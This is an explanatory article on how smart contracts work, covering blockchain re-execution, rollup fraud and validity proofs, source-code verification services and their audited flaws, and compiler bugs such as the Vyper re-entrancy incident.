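# Smart contracts and "code is law": checking that the code you read is the code that ran

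## What a smart contract promises and where the idea came from

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them according to its own rules. People use smart contracts to lend and borrow, trade digital currencies, run lotteries and pool money for investment. Because the program controls the assets, the two sides of a deal don't have to leave them with a bank or a lawyer. Anyone can also inspect the program, so a borrower can read the rules of her loan before she signs up and check afterwards that the same rules produced the outcome.

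### Blockchains, accounts and code

A blockchain is a public database that many computers, called nodes, copy and update together. The nodes add new entries in batches called blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed formula computes from data of any length. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash. This makes old entries very hard to edit unnoticed. According to *Technical intro to Ethereum*, a page of the Ethereum project's documentation, a change to one block would alter every later block, and the whole network would have to agree to it.

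Ethereum, the blockchain that most writing on smart contracts uses as its example, runs programs as well as storing data. Every node keeps a copy of the state of one imaginary machine, the Ethereum Virtual Machine, and any user can ask the network to run a program on it. The user pays a fee in ether, Ethereum's own currency. The fee rises with the amount of computation, so nobody can clog the network for free with a program that never ends.

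An account is an entry in this shared record, with an address and a balance. A person controls an ordinary account with a private key, which is a long secret number. The key produces digital signatures, and anyone can check that a signature came from the key's holder without learning the key. A smart contract also has an account, but according to *Ethereum accounts*, that account has no private key. The contract's code alone determines what leaves the account.

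A transaction is a signed instruction from an account. In an example in *Transactions*, Bob sends Alice 1 ether and his balance falls by 1.0042 ether, because he also pays a fee of 0.0042 ether. If Bob sends the transaction to a contract instead, the network runs the contract's code, using any data he included in the transaction. A contract can't start by itself, so someone has to send a transaction to start it.

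Programmers write contracts as source code, in languages such as Solidity that a trained person can read. The virtual machine can't interpret Solidity, so a compiler translates the source code into bytecode, a long run of machine instructions, and a special transaction places the bytecode at a new address. The blockchain stores and executes only the bytecode. The translation loses information, as Sourcify's *What is source code verification?* explains, and nobody can reverse it to recover the original text. The bytecode is public but close to unreadable, so a borrower who wants to see the terms needs the source code from whoever wrote it.

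### From the vending machine to "code is law"

The idea is older than blockchains. Nick Szabo, a programmer and legal scholar, coined the term "smart contract" in the early 1990s. *Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1994) defined it as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". Szabo hoped that such protocols would reduce fraud, enforcement costs and the need for trusted intermediaries. One of his examples was a car bought on credit. The car runs only for whoever holds the right cryptographic keys, and if the owner stops paying, the protocol returns control of the keys to the bank. Szabo noted that it would be rude to cut off the car while it was doing 75 on the freeway, so the protocol needs exceptions for hardship and practical circumstances, and someone has to think of them beforehand.

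Szabo later offered a humbler ancestor of the smart contract, the vending machine. A simple mechanism compares the coins inserted with the price, then dispenses a snack and change without a shopkeeper present. The machine is secure enough if breaking into it costs more than the till contains. *Introduction to smart contracts*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, still uses the comparison. It includes a vending machine written in Solidity that sells cupcakes for 1 ether each and lets only its owner restock it.

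Szabo also worried about whether people would know what they were agreeing to. He used the phrase "smart fine print" for things software does without the affected person's knowledge. His example was the supermarket till, which may or may not link customers' names to their purchases in a database, and the clerks don't know whether it does.

The phrase "code is law" grew out of a separate debate about who controls the internet. *The Code Is the Law*, a 1999 column on the Tech Insider site, applied the phrase to browser cookies and to the identity number Intel built into its Pentium III chip. The column argued that design choices like these mattered to liberty as much as legislation did.

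The law professor Lawrence Lessig made the fullest case that software regulates what people can do online. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) argued that governments had little control over the internet because its basic protocols carried data without establishing who had sent it or what it contained. But engineers could make control easy on the same network by adding layers that identified users and rated content. In a draft from the following month, *Cyberspace's Constitution*, he listed architecture with laws, norms and markets as things that regulate behaviour.

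Lessig wanted the public to scrutinise code as it does Acts of Congress, and sometimes to overrule that code. When users discovered that the music program RealJukebox was reporting on the contents of their hard drives, he thought the law could help by treating the data as their property. He was asking for more legal control over code, and never proposed that code should replace the law.

Ethereum gave Szabo's term its present meaning. Bitcoin, the earlier blockchain, could already run simple scripts, such as one that held a payment until a certain time or until several people had signed. Ethereum's designers wanted users to be able to write any kind of rule. According to an encyclopedia entry titled *Smart Contracts*, Vitalik Buterin, when he introduced Ethereum in 2014, called a smart contract "essentially an automated agent that lives on the Ethereum network". This definition doesn't mention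 a promise or parties. Mik's *Smart Contracts* (2022) lists several inconsistent definitions and notes that the stock examples in the technical literature, such as casinos, lotteries and tokens, aren't contracts in the legal sense.

Among Ethereum's users "code is law" then came to mean that whatever the code permits is the agreement. The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts in 2016, is the best-known case. Its organizers made clear that the code contained the participants' entire agreement, including all means of enforcement, as Rodrigues (2018), in *Law and the Blockchain*, recounts. The disclaimer on DAO Wiki's *Token* page likewise limited the fund's tokens to use "under the terms of The DAO's smart contract code". (Someone soon used a flaw in that code to siphon off about $50 million.)

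Hinkes (2021) describes an ideal in which code both creates and enforces the rules. He argues that parties can move towards it by agreeing in advance to defer to the code, which makes a lawsuit less attractive, though absolute deference may never be achievable. Blockworks' *'Code is law,' revisited, in new feature doc* (2025) reported that courts have tended to treat the slogan "code is law" as legally meaningless.

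So "code is law" can mean Lessig's description of how software constrains people or The DAO's rule for settling disputes. One can accept the description and reject the rule. Proof that a particular program ran doesn't establish that everyone had agreed to whatever it allowed.

### A loan in ten lines

Suppose a borrower owns 1 ether, worth 2,500 dollars, and wants cash without selling it. A lender has put 1,500 dollar tokens into a smart contract. (A dollar token is a unit on the blockchain that its issuer intends to be worth one dollar.) The borrower hands over the ether as collateral and receives the tokens. If the value of the ether falls below 150% of the loan, that is below 2,250 dollars, the contract can sell it to repay the lender. Without interest or a due date, the program might look like this in pseudocode, a simplified notation for code:

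```
function open():                      // borrower only
    take 1 ether from borrower; send 1500 tokens to borrower
    debt = 1500
function repay():                     // borrower only
    take debt from borrower; send it to lender
    send 1 ether to borrower; debt = 0
function liquidate():                 // anyone
    require price_of_ether() < 1.5 * debt
    proceeds = sell 1 ether for tokens
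    send debt to lender; send the rest to borrower; debt = 0
```

To open the loan, the contract takes the borrower's ether, pays out 1,500 tokens and records a debt of 1,500. To repay, the borrower sends what she owes, and the contract passes it to the lender, returns the ether and sets the debt to zero. To liquidate the loan, or force a sale of the collateral, the contract looks up the price of ether and compares it with one and a half times the debt. The word "require" means execution stops unless the condition holds. If it does, the contract sells the ether, pays the lender and gives the borrower the remainder.

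If the price falls to 2,200 dollars and the collateral is sold, the sale brings in 2,200 tokens (ignoring fees), of which the lender gets 1,500 and the borrower 700. The borrower also keeps the 1,500 she borrowed, so she is no poorer than if she had held on to the ether, but she won't benefit if the price recovers. At the threshold, the collateral is still worth 750 dollars more than the debt, so the lender can absorb some further fall in the price before the sale goes through. The borrower has much less room, because any drop of more than 10% from the starting price exposes her to liquidation. Someone, most likely the lender, still has to send the transaction that triggers it.

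### What the borrower can check

A smart contract guarantees that anyone can read its source code and check that the network executed the code that source compiles to. This guarantee has two parts.

One part is that the published source code compiles to the bytecode at the contract's address. Otherwise the ten lines above are only a claim about what the contract does. Sourcify's *A Technical Walkthrough of Source Code Verification* warns that a swindler can post harmless code on a public site and direct deposits to an address that holds a malicious program. Source verification guards against this by recompiling the published source code and comparing the result with the bytecode on the chain. It works because compilation is deterministic, which means that the same source files and compiler settings always produce the same bytecode, according to *Verifying smart contracts*.

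The other part is that the network executed only that bytecode when the borrower's ether moved. On Ethereum, the evidence is that other participants verify each user's request for a computation and carry out the computation themselves, so the borrower doesn't depend on a single operator's report.

A bank's loan agreement might contain the same 150% rule, but the program that applies it runs on the bank's own server. The customer can't read its source code or compare that code with what the server runs. If the bank sells her collateral, she can't tell whether the program or an employee did it. She also can't check for herself whether the bank changed the software, reversed an entry or used a bad price. She relies on auditors, regulators, courts and the bank's wish to keep its customers. They give her substantial protection, but all of it depends on other people, and much of it comes after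 the damage.

Enthusiasts often credit smart contracts with far more than these two parts. Mik collects examples, among them a promise of "absolute confidence in possible outcomes" from an early technical paper on Ethereum. She objects that nobody can write perfect code, and that visible, unchangeable rules may still misstate what the parties agreed. This is a good objection to the larger promises. It doesn't touch the guarantee as stated here, since a borrower who has made both checks does know which program moved her ether. To be confident that the loan will turn out as she expects, she needs four more things to be true, and neither check establishes any of them:

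1. The code cannot be replaced. Bytecode at an ordinary contract's address stays as it is, but a contract can forward its calls to a second contract that holds the rules, and in some designs the holder of a special key can swap that second contract for another. If the new version said 1.7 instead of 1.5, the threshold would jump to 2,550 dollars, and a borrower who had put up 2,500 would face liquidation at once.

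2. The result stands. Nobody reverses the sale afterwards, whether by changing the blockchain's records, as Ethereum's community did after the loss at The DAO, or by going to court.

3. The inputs are true. A contract can't look up the price of ether on outside markets. Ethereum's designers excluded this on purpose, because reliance on outside information could upset the agreement among the nodes. An oracle, a service that supplies a contract with facts from outside the blockchain, has to provide the figure. If the oracle reports 2,200 dollars while ether trades at 2,500, the contract will sell the collateral, and every line will have run exactly as written.

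4. The reader understands the code. Source verification identifies the right text to read. It is separate from formal verification, which tries to establish that a program behaves as intended, and neither one does the borrower's reading for her. The ten lines above contain no function for adding collateral when the price drops, and no warning before the sale. A borrower who is used to a phone call from her bank could read every line correctly and still not notice that these are missing.

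## How a blockchain shows which code ran

Suppose ether falls to 2,200 dollars and the lender calls `liquidate` to get his money back. The contract sells the borrower's ether, and she wants to know whether the program she read is the one that ran. Anyone can check this by running the same program again from the same starting point and comparing the result with the public record. Nobody on Ethereum issues a certificate, so this comparison is her evidence.

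### From signature to result

The procedure comes from Wood's *Ethereum*, a formal specification known as the Yellow Paper. According to Ethereum's page for the paper, it covers the protocol only up to an upgrade in April 2023, and developers keep a version written in Python up to date. The revisions have not changed the steps below.

The lender's wallet software writes a transaction. It contains the loan contract's address, data that picks out the `liquidate` function, a count of the transactions he has sent before, a limit on how much computation he will pay for, a price for that computation, and his signature. Every node that receives the transaction checks that the signature is valid, that the count matches the one in his account, and that his balance covers the largest possible fee. The count prevents anyone from submitting the same signed transaction twice.

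The address identifies the contract's account, which has four fields: a counter, a balance, a hash that summarises the contract's stored data (here, the debt of 1,500 tokens) and a hash of the contract's bytecode, called the code hash. In Wood's specification, the code hash is the only field that can't change after the contract is created. Each node stores bytecode under its hash, so it runs the contract by reading the code hash from the account and fetching the matching bytecode. The lender can't substitute a different program, because a transaction that calls a contract has no field for one.

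Each instruction uses a set amount of gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation. Suppose the lender allows up to 200,000 units for `liquidate` and offers ten billionths of an ether for each. The network takes 0.002 ether from him before the program starts. If the program uses 120,000 units, he pays 0.0012 ether and gets the other 0.0008 back. If the gas runs out before the program finishes, he loses the whole fee and the nodes discard every change the program had made, so the contract can't sell the ether and then fail to pay the lender. Every node counts the same amount of gas for each instruction, so they all run out at the same instruction.

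Someone then has to put the transaction in a block. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks a validator, a participant who has deposited 32 ether for the right to propose blocks and vote on them. The validator chooses some transactions, puts them in order and executes them. Wood describes each execution with one formula, which in words is:

```
new state = F(old state, transaction)
```

The state is the full list of accounts, with their balances, code hashes and stored data. F is the rulebook, including the rules for running bytecode. For a block of three transactions, the validator applies F three times:

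```
final state = F(F(F(old state, T1), T2), T3)
```

The validator writes a hash of the final state, called the state root, into the block's header. Every other node starts from the same old state, runs the same transactions in the same order and computes its own root. The block is valid only if the two roots match. In the Ethereum Foundation's Python specification, a function named `state_transition` checks each block and raises an `InvalidBlock` error if a check fails. The software company LambdaClass points out that comparing every account instead of the roots would take a great deal of computation.

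Validators vote on the blocks they have checked. Once validators holding two thirds of the deposited ether have voted for a checkpoint, the software treats everything up to that point as final and will not revert it. Each block also commits to a receipt for each transaction, which records whether the transaction succeeded and how much gas the block had used by then.

A matching root shows only that the recorded result is what this bytecode produces from these inputs. A node that ran a faster, equivalent program would compute the same root. This makes no difference to the borrower, whose money ends up in the same place either way.

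### Checking one account without the whole chain

The state root is more useful than an ordinary hash of a long list, because it is the top of a Merkle tree. In a Merkle tree, the computer hashes each record, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. Take four accounts whose records have the hashes a, b, c and d, where c belongs to the loan contract:

```
root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )
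```

To show the borrower what the loan contract's record contains, a node sends her the record and two hashes, d and H(a, b). She hashes the record to get c, hashes c together with d, hashes the result together with H(a, b), and compares the final hash with the root in the block header. If the node had altered one digit of the record, the two wouldn't match. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of accounts it can hold and adds one hash to those the node sends, so for a million accounts she would need about 20.

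Ethereum's tree splits sixteen ways at each fork instead of two, and the hash of an account's address determines the path to it, as *Merkle Patricia Trie* explains. Five levels are enough for about a million accounts, though a proof may need up to 15 neighbouring hashes at each level. The hash of the contract's stored data is the root of a smaller tree, so the borrower can use a second proof of the same kind to check that the recorded debt is 1,500.

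Node software has a standard request for all this, `eth_getProof`. According to OnFinality, a company that sells access to nodes, the reply contains the account's balance and code hash along with the proof, and the user recomputes the root on her own machine. She can then hash the bytecode she expected to find at the address and see whether it gives the same code hash. (Tying that bytecode to readable source is the job of source verification.)

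A Merkle proof is only as reliable as the root used to check it. It shows that a record belongs to a certain state, but not whether honest execution led to that state. Someone has to run the transactions to establish that.

### Why a contract has no clock and no internet connection

Re-execution works only if honest nodes always get the same answer. Suppose the function `price_of_ether()` looked up a price on a website. One node gets 2,249 dollars, and another gets 2,251 a second later. The liquidation threshold is 2,250, so the first node sells the borrower's ether and the second doesn't. Their roots then differ, and each node treats the other as faulty. If a node joined the network next year and re-ran the old blocks, its result would be even less likely to match, because it would use next year's price.

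Contract code therefore has to be deterministic, and it can read only what every node already has, namely the transaction, the stored state and the block. This rules out several things that programmers normally take for granted:

- A contract has no clock. It reads a timestamp from the block's header. In Wood's early version, whoever made the block supplied this, and it had to be later than the previous block's.
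- It can't roll dice. Since September 2022 contracts have been able to read a value called `prevrandao`, listed in Blockscout's *EVM Version Information*, which stands in for a random number. All nodes read the same value from the block, so a lottery has the same winner however often people re-run it.
- It can't fetch a price, so an oracle sends one in a transaction and the contract reads the stored number.
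- It can't keep a secret from the nodes, since they need all its data to run it.

The virtual machine's arithmetic uses only whole numbers of up to 256 bits, so a programmer would have to write the loan's `1.5 * debt` as something like `3 * debt / 2`.

### What it would take to record a false result

Suppose the lender is also a dishonest validator. Ether is at 2,400 dollars, so the `require` line should stop any liquidation. When his turn comes, he proposes a block in which the liquidation has gone through anyway. Every full node (a node that executes all transactions itself) runs the transaction, which fails at the `require` line. The node therefore computes a different root from the one in his block and ignores the block.

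Buying more votes wouldn't help him. *What everyone gets wrong about 51% attacks* (Feist, 2021) compares the arrangement to the separation of powers. Validators decide the order of transactions, but they can't impose new rules on everyone else. Even a majority can't spend ether from an address without its private key, or create more ether than the rules allow.

A large share of the votes does buy other powers. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* lists them by the share of all deposited ether that the attacker controls:

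| Attacker's share | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| About a third | Stop new blocks from becoming final |
| 34% | Make two conflicting histories final, given some control over when messages arrive, at the cost of the attacker's whole deposit |
| Over half | Keep chosen transactions out, and reorder recent blocks |
| Two thirds | Make a preferred history final, and undo blocks that were already final |

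A majority could use these powers to keep the borrower's `repay` transaction out of every block while the price falls from 2,400 dollars to 2,200, and then let the lender's `liquidate` through. She could re-run every instruction afterwards and find no error, because the contract worked properly on the transactions it received. The main deterrent is that the attackers' own deposits could lose most of their value if users abandoned the attackers' version of the chain for another.

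An attacker who wants an impossible sale accepted has to get it past the people who check the chain. Feist's argument depends on ordinary users running full nodes. If a chain became so expensive to run that only validators and exchanges did it, he warns, they could change the rules together, and other users would have no way of knowing. Hardly anyone runs a full node on a phone. A phone can run a light client, which checks how the validators voted without executing the transactions, so a dishonest majority of validators can trick it into following an invalid chain. A borrower who trusts her wallet provider's server is even more exposed, because that one company could deceive her without controlling any votes.

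Full nodes have weaknesses too. A new one has to trust a recent state hash as its starting point. And if most validators run the same software and it contains a bug, they could make a wrong result final without any attacker. This is probably a more likely way for a false execution to enter the record than a deliberate attack, because nobody has to risk a large sum of money.

### Fraud proofs: accept the result unless someone objects

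Having every node re-run every transaction is slow. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* puts the capacity of blockchains like Ethereum at a few dozen transactions per second. Raising the limit would make full nodes more expensive to run, with the danger Feist describes. Developers have therefore built rollups, which are networks that execute transactions on their own computers and post compressed data about them to Ethereum, along with the rollup's new state root. A contract on Ethereum holds the users' deposits and needs a way to check whether the root is correct without re-running all the transactions, since that would cancel the rollup's savings in computation.

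An optimistic rollup treats the root as correct unless someone challenges it. On the rollup Arbitrum, the contract confirms a root after 6.4 days without a challenge, according to Arbitrum's *BoLD*. Delphi Creative's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)* found that a challenge period of about seven days is typical.

Suppose the loan is on such a rollup and the operator posts a root that includes the impossible sale at 2,400 dollars. A challenger re-runs the batch and gets a different root. The batch took one million steps, far too many for the contract on Ethereum to repeat. But both sides agree on the state of the machine before the first step, and they disagree about its state after the last. So they look at the midpoint, and each side commits to a hash of the state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the error must lie in the second half.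 If they differ, there is an error in the first half. The next round splits that half in the same way, and so on:

| Rounds played | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 31,250 |
| 10 | about 977 |
| 15 | about 31 |
| 20 | 1 |

Twenty rounds are enough because halving 1,048,576 instructions 20 times leaves one. A batch a thousand times longer would need only ten more rounds. After the last round, the two sides agree on the state before a single instruction but disagree about the state after it. Here, that might be the instruction that compares 2,400 with 2,250. The contract on Ethereum executes that instruction, using Merkle proofs to check the few pieces of data it needs, and rejects the false claim. Optimism's *Fault proofs* describes the same bisection game, which anyone may start.

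Lying at the midpoints doesn't help the operator, because a series of states that begins correctly and ends incorrectly must contain a step where it goes wrong, and the game finds one. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* comes with a computer-checked proof that an honest player always wins the particular games in its design. The loser typically forfeits a deposit, as *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains, so posting a false root usually costs the operator money.

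This all assumes that someone honest is watching. Cartesi, which develops another system of this kind, says it needs one honest participant to monitor the rollup and submit a valid claim when needed. That participant needs all the transaction data to re-run the batch, so optimistic rollups have to post it on Ethereum. She must also get her challenge into a block before the challenge period ends. A majority that censors transactions is therefore more dangerous here than on Ethereum itself, because it could let a false result stand by keeping every challenge out for the whole period.

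A challenger can protect users only if they can also afford the fees and deposits of a long dispute. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, examines three designs that aim to let anyone take part, those of Arbitrum, Optimism and Cartesi, and claims that all three are vulnerable.

### Validity proofs: check a short proof before accepting

For each batch of transactions, a validity rollup gives its contract on Ethereum a SNARK, a short proof that the new state root follows from the old state and those transactions. The contract checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the batch, and accepts the new root only if the check passes. Nobody has to watch for wrong results or wait a week for objections.

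A short proof can be used to check a million steps of execution. In simplified form, the prover writes the execution out as a table with one row per step, and turns the machine's rules into equations that neighbouring rows must satisfy. It then encodes the table as polynomials, which are formulas that can be drawn as curves. If any row breaks a rule, an equation between two of these curves fails. Two different curves of degree one million can meet in at most a million points, so if the verifier tests them at a point picked at random from 2^128 possibilities, a false claim has a chance of less than one in 10^32 of passing. The prover has to commit to its curves first, and a hash of that commitment then determines the point, so the prover can't choose a convenient one.

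Most people call these networks ZK rollups, after "zero-knowledge", a property that lets a proof hide some of its inputs. *Unaligned Incentives* uses "validity rollups" instead, because the proofs needn't hide anything. The proofs do let some rollups publish less data, posting only the changes to the state and not the transactions that caused them. A borrower on such a rollup could see that her debt had gone to zero and know that the rules allowed it, but she might not be able to use Ethereum's data alone to replay the call that cleared it.

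Here she relies on mathematics and the software that applies it. Firsov and Livshits's *The Ouroboros of ZK* calls for formal verification of the program that checks the proofs, because a mistake in it could let a false result through. The cryptography also differs between systems. StarkWare's *ZK Rollups Explained* warns that most validity rollups use proofs that quantum computers could break and that need a trusted setup, a preparatory step that uses secret numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could later forge proofs. StarkWare sells an alternative without these two weaknesses, so it has an interest in pointing them out.

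### Where rollups stand in 2026

Optimistic rollups still carry the larger volume of transactions. *Empirical Analysis of TEE-Enabled Rollup Designs* attributes this to lower costs and faster provisional confirmation when nobody raises a dispute. In most rollups of both types, a single operator called the sequencer decides the order of transactions. A working proof system prevents the sequencer from inventing a result, but the sequencer can still leave out someone's transaction. Arbitrum therefore lets users force a transaction in after a delay.

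The two methods are also starting to merge. Base's *ZK Prover* describes a service that produces zero-knowledge proofs for both proposed checkpoints and disputes. Any suitably equipped operator can run it. Other developers want to move some or all of the checking from each rollup's contracts into Ethereum, according to *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025).

For now, people can often overrule the proofs. L2BEAT, a site that monitors these networks, requires a proof system to call a network a rollup. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported that before L2BEAT introduced this requirement, the operators of most such networks could steal or freeze users' funds. L2BEAT also grades networks by stage. At Stage 1 the proofs are in operation, but a security council, a small group with emergency powers, can pause the network or override the outcome. At Stage 2 the council has no such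 override, and the data site growthepie reports that very few networks have reached this stage as of 2026. A borrower on almost any other rollup has to trust a council as well as the proofs.

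## How published source code is matched to the deployed code

The borrower can find out which bytecode sold her ether, but the ten lines she read were source code. Most people rely on a website to check that the two match. The best known is Etherscan, a site for browsing Ethereum's records, which displays a contract's source code once it has passed the check. Blockscout is a similar open-source site, and Sourcify is an open-source project that specialises in source verification.

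### Recompile, fetch, compare

Anyone can submit source code for any contract, including someone who had nothing to do with writing it. The service then works through four steps:

1. It takes in the contract's address, the source files, the compiler version and the compiler settings.
2. It compiles the files with that version and those settings. The result has two parts. The creation code runs once, to set up the contract, and the runtime code stays at the address and handles every later call.
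3. It fetches the deployed code. A node supplies the runtime code on request, and the creation code is in the transaction that created the contract.
4. It compares the compiled code with the deployed code and publishes the source files if they match.

The right source code can still fail verification if the submitter gives the wrong compiler version or optimisation settings, according to Etherscan's *Common Verification Errors*. Even with the right settings, some bytes will differ because the source files alone don't determine them. *Abusing the Ethereum Smart Contract Verification Services for Fun and Profit* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2024) describes how the three services handle these bytes.

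The data in a creation transaction can include constructor arguments, which are inputs to the part of a contract that runs once, at creation. If the loan contract's constructor took the lender's address as an input, the transaction would contain the creation code followed by that address. The service therefore checks that the data begins with the compiled code. It should also check that the rest makes sense as constructor arguments.

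Immutable variables are values that the constructor sets permanently and writes into the runtime code. They aren't available when the code is compiled, so the compiler leaves blanks for them. The service copies the missing values from the deployed code into the blanks and compares everything else. Ma and colleagues object that the copied values match by definition, so nobody has checked them. If the loan's 150% threshold were an immutable variable, the borrower would have to look up the number on the chain.

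A contract can also call a linked library, which is shared code at another address. The contract's bytecode contains the library's address but not its code, so a match covers only the contract itself. (Similarly, the verified source of a proxy contract may cover only the shell that forwards calls.)

The Solidity compiler adds a metadata hash to the bytecode. It writes a metadata file that lists the compiler settings and a hash of each source file, then hashes the metadata file. Changing one comment changes the hash of the source file, and therefore the metadata hash.

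### Exact and partial matches

Sourcify's *Exact Match vs Match* grades results by whether the metadata hash agrees. In an exact match, the compiled and deployed code are the same byte for byte, including the metadata hash but excluding library addresses and immutable variables. If everything agrees except the metadata hash, the result is a "match". Sourcify used to call this a "partial match", but the name led some users to think their contracts had failed.

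A partial match allows comments and the names of internal variables to differ from the originals. The program still does the same thing, but readers rely on names to understand it. For example, a variable that holds the developer's address could appear in the published version as `borrowerRefund`.

If a service compares only the runtime code, the published constructor can also differ from the deployed one. Suppose the loan contract's constructor stores the address of the oracle that will supply the price of ether. A swindler deploys a version that stores the address of an oracle he controls, then publishes source code that names a reputable one. The runtime code contains neither the constructor nor the oracle's address, which is in the contract's stored data, so it matches even though the metadata hash differs. Sourcify gives a similar example, in which the false constructor misstates who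 owns the contract, and argues that including the metadata hash is the only foolproof check.

The three services also differed in other ways when Ma and colleagues examined them. Etherscan keeps its software secret, so its column rests on their inferences from tests:

| | Etherscan | Sourcify | Blockscout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service's own software | Closed | Open | Open |
| Code it compares | Creation and runtime | Runtime, then creation if that fails | Creation |
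| Replaces an earlier result | No | Yes, if an exact match follows a partial one | No |
| Shortcuts | Passes any contract with the same runtime code as a verified one | None | Same as Etherscan, and also accepts Sourcify's results |

The shortcut for copies saves a lot of work, because some contracts create thousands of others with identical runtime code. But contracts with the same runtime code can have different constructors, so the swindler's trick is a risk here too.

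Sourcify began partly as a response to Etherscan's central position. Solidity's *Sourcify FAQ* (2020) says that if Etherscan went down, nobody could reach the source code it had verified.

### How many contracts have readable source

Very few deployed contracts have verified source code, if every contract counts equally. Ma and colleagues cite figures of less than 1% on Etherscan, 0.7% on Sourcify and 0.3% on Blockscout. These figures include only contracts that someone submitted by hand, not copies that were verified automatically. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Daily deployed contracts on Ethereum surged 20x* (2026) reported about 100,000 new contracts and about 300 verifications a day on Ethereum, or 0.3%. It gave no method, so this is a rough guide at best. The number of verified contracts is nevertheless growing quickly. Sourcify (2026) counted 38.5 million across all the blockchains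 it covers, up from 11 million at the end of 2025.

Published source code is much more common among heavily used contracts. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) checked Etherscan for the 50,000 Ethereum contracts that had received the most transactions since 2021 and found that only 7,328 of them, or 15%, had no published source code. A borrower who sticks to busy contracts will therefore usually find source code to read.

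### What an audit of the three services found

Ma and colleagues read the code of Sourcify and Blockscout, and tested Etherscan from outside by deploying specially made contracts and seeing which source code it accepted for them. They worked on a test network, so no real money was at stake. They also deployed copies of ten widely used contracts, got false source code accepted for them, and then submitted the real source code to see whether it could replace the false version. They told the services about each flaw within 30 minutes of confirming it.

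They found eight types of flaw:

| Flaw | Who could abuse it | Fixed by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Some compiler features let a writer dictate the bytecode directly, so a forger can copy someone's bytecode into "source code" | A stranger | No |
| The service ran the submitted constructor to work out immutable values, and trusted the result | A stranger | Yes |
| The service accepted code that matched only the beginning of the deployed code | A stranger | Yes |
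| Different code could later appear at a verified address | The developer | No |
| The service didn't check the code of linked libraries | The developer | At Blockscout only |
| The service skipped working code that it mistook for metadata or a library address | The developer | Yes |
| A new submission could overwrite another contract's stored source files | The developer | Yes |
| The page didn't show which of two contracts with the same name was the deployed one | The developer | At Blockscout, but not Etherscan |

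Etherscan had four exploitable flaws, Sourcify seven and Blockscout eight, for a total of 19. That total slightly overstates the problem, because Blockscout inherited five of its eight by accepting Sourcify's results. By the time the final paper appeared, Sourcify and Blockscout had confirmed all 15 of their flaws and fixed 10, several within 12 hours, while Etherscan had confirmed none of its four.

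The flaws that a stranger can exploit allow what Ma and colleagues call adversarial verification, in which someone attaches false source code to another person's contract. The false code might contain an obvious security hole or a link to a scam site. Ma and colleagues found a real example on a test network, with a phishing link and a fake chat channel. The real developer couldn't replace the false code afterwards on Etherscan or Blockscout. Until the flaws were fixed, about 58.9 million contracts with no verified source on Sourcify were open to this attack.

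The other flaws let a developer deploy a malicious contract and show the public a harmless one. This is the more serious danger for the borrower, since she might deposit her ether because she trusts the harmless contract. In one confirmed case, an attacker targeted Tornado Cash, a service that makes ether payments harder to trace and lets its users vote on changes to it. The attacker won the users' trust with the source code of one proposal and then put different code at the same address. The attack cost about 750,000 dollars.

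Ma and colleagues also found 244 contracts whose published libraries seemed to differ from the ones they called, and confirmed at least six. In one case, the exchange Saddle Finance had published a corrected library, but its contract still called an old version with a pricing bug. Attackers took $7.2 million. The paper classifies this as fraud, but an outside observer couldn't tell it from an honest mistake.

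Some of the remaining flaws are hard to remove because ordinary contracts also use the compiler features that help forgers, which make programs cheaper to run. For other flaws, the services thought users should look out for scams themselves, though they were considering clearer warnings. Ethereum has since mostly closed one gap. Since an upgrade in March 2024, a contract can delete its code only in the transaction that created it, so a developer can no longer verify harmless code, delete it and put something else in its place.

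### When the compiler is at fault

All these checks assume that the compiler translates correctly. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler could insert a backdoor into a program without any trace in the compiler's own source code. He started with a C compiler written in C and modified it so that it inserted a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program.

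Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the routine, so Thompson added another, which recognised when the compiler was being recompiled and inserted both routines into the new copy. After compiling this version once, he could delete both routines from the source. Every new copy of the compiler would then have source code that showed neither routine, but would still produce a login program that accepted the secret password.

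A Solidity compiler with a routine like this could turn the loan's 1.5 into 1.7. If the developer and the verification services all used it, they would all get the same altered bytecode, and the borrower would see an exact match.

A compiler can do similar damage by accident. Versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 of the compiler for Vyper, a contract language modelled on Python, produced locks that didn't work. On 30 July 2023 attackers exploited this flaw to drain several asset pools at the exchange Curve. Blockchain News' *Curve Finance and the Vyper Vulnerability* put the losses at about 70 million dollars.

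The locks were meant to prevent re-entrancy. When a contract sends ether to another contract, the recipient's code runs immediately and can call back into the sender before the sender has finished updating its records. The Curve pools sent out ether before making some important updates, so a call at that moment would use outdated figures. A programmer marks the functions for adding and removing assets with `@nonreentrant("lock")`, which should make them share one lock so that neither can start while the other is running. The faulty compilers gave each function a separate lock, so an attacker in the middle of a withdrawal could still make a deposit, though he couldn't start another withdrawal.

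According to a post-mortem by Vyper's developers, they introduced the bug in version 0.2.15 while fixing another one. They had withdrawn two earlier releases because locks could overlap with other stored data, and their fix left out the check that gave each lock name a single place in storage. They had no test for two functions sharing a lock, so the bug remained for four months. Version 0.3.1 removed it at the end of 2021, but in one of the two changes involved, the bug was described as a waste of storage space, and nobody warned the projects whose contracts were already running. Those contracts kept their faulty bytecode, and the attack came 20 months later.

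Source verification would have passed all of them, because it has to use the same compiler version as the developer and so reproduces that version's mistakes. Reading the source code more carefully might catch an ordinary bug, but it wouldn't have helped here because the source code was correct.

### Checking the verifier and the compiler

A borrower who doesn't trust the websites can recompile the source code herself and fetch the deployed bytecode through a light client. This protects her if someone hacks the verification service. Sourcify (2025) says that its software has been able to recompile code in a web browser since 2025, but that hardware wallets, the small devices on which many people keep their private keys, are too weak to run a compiler.

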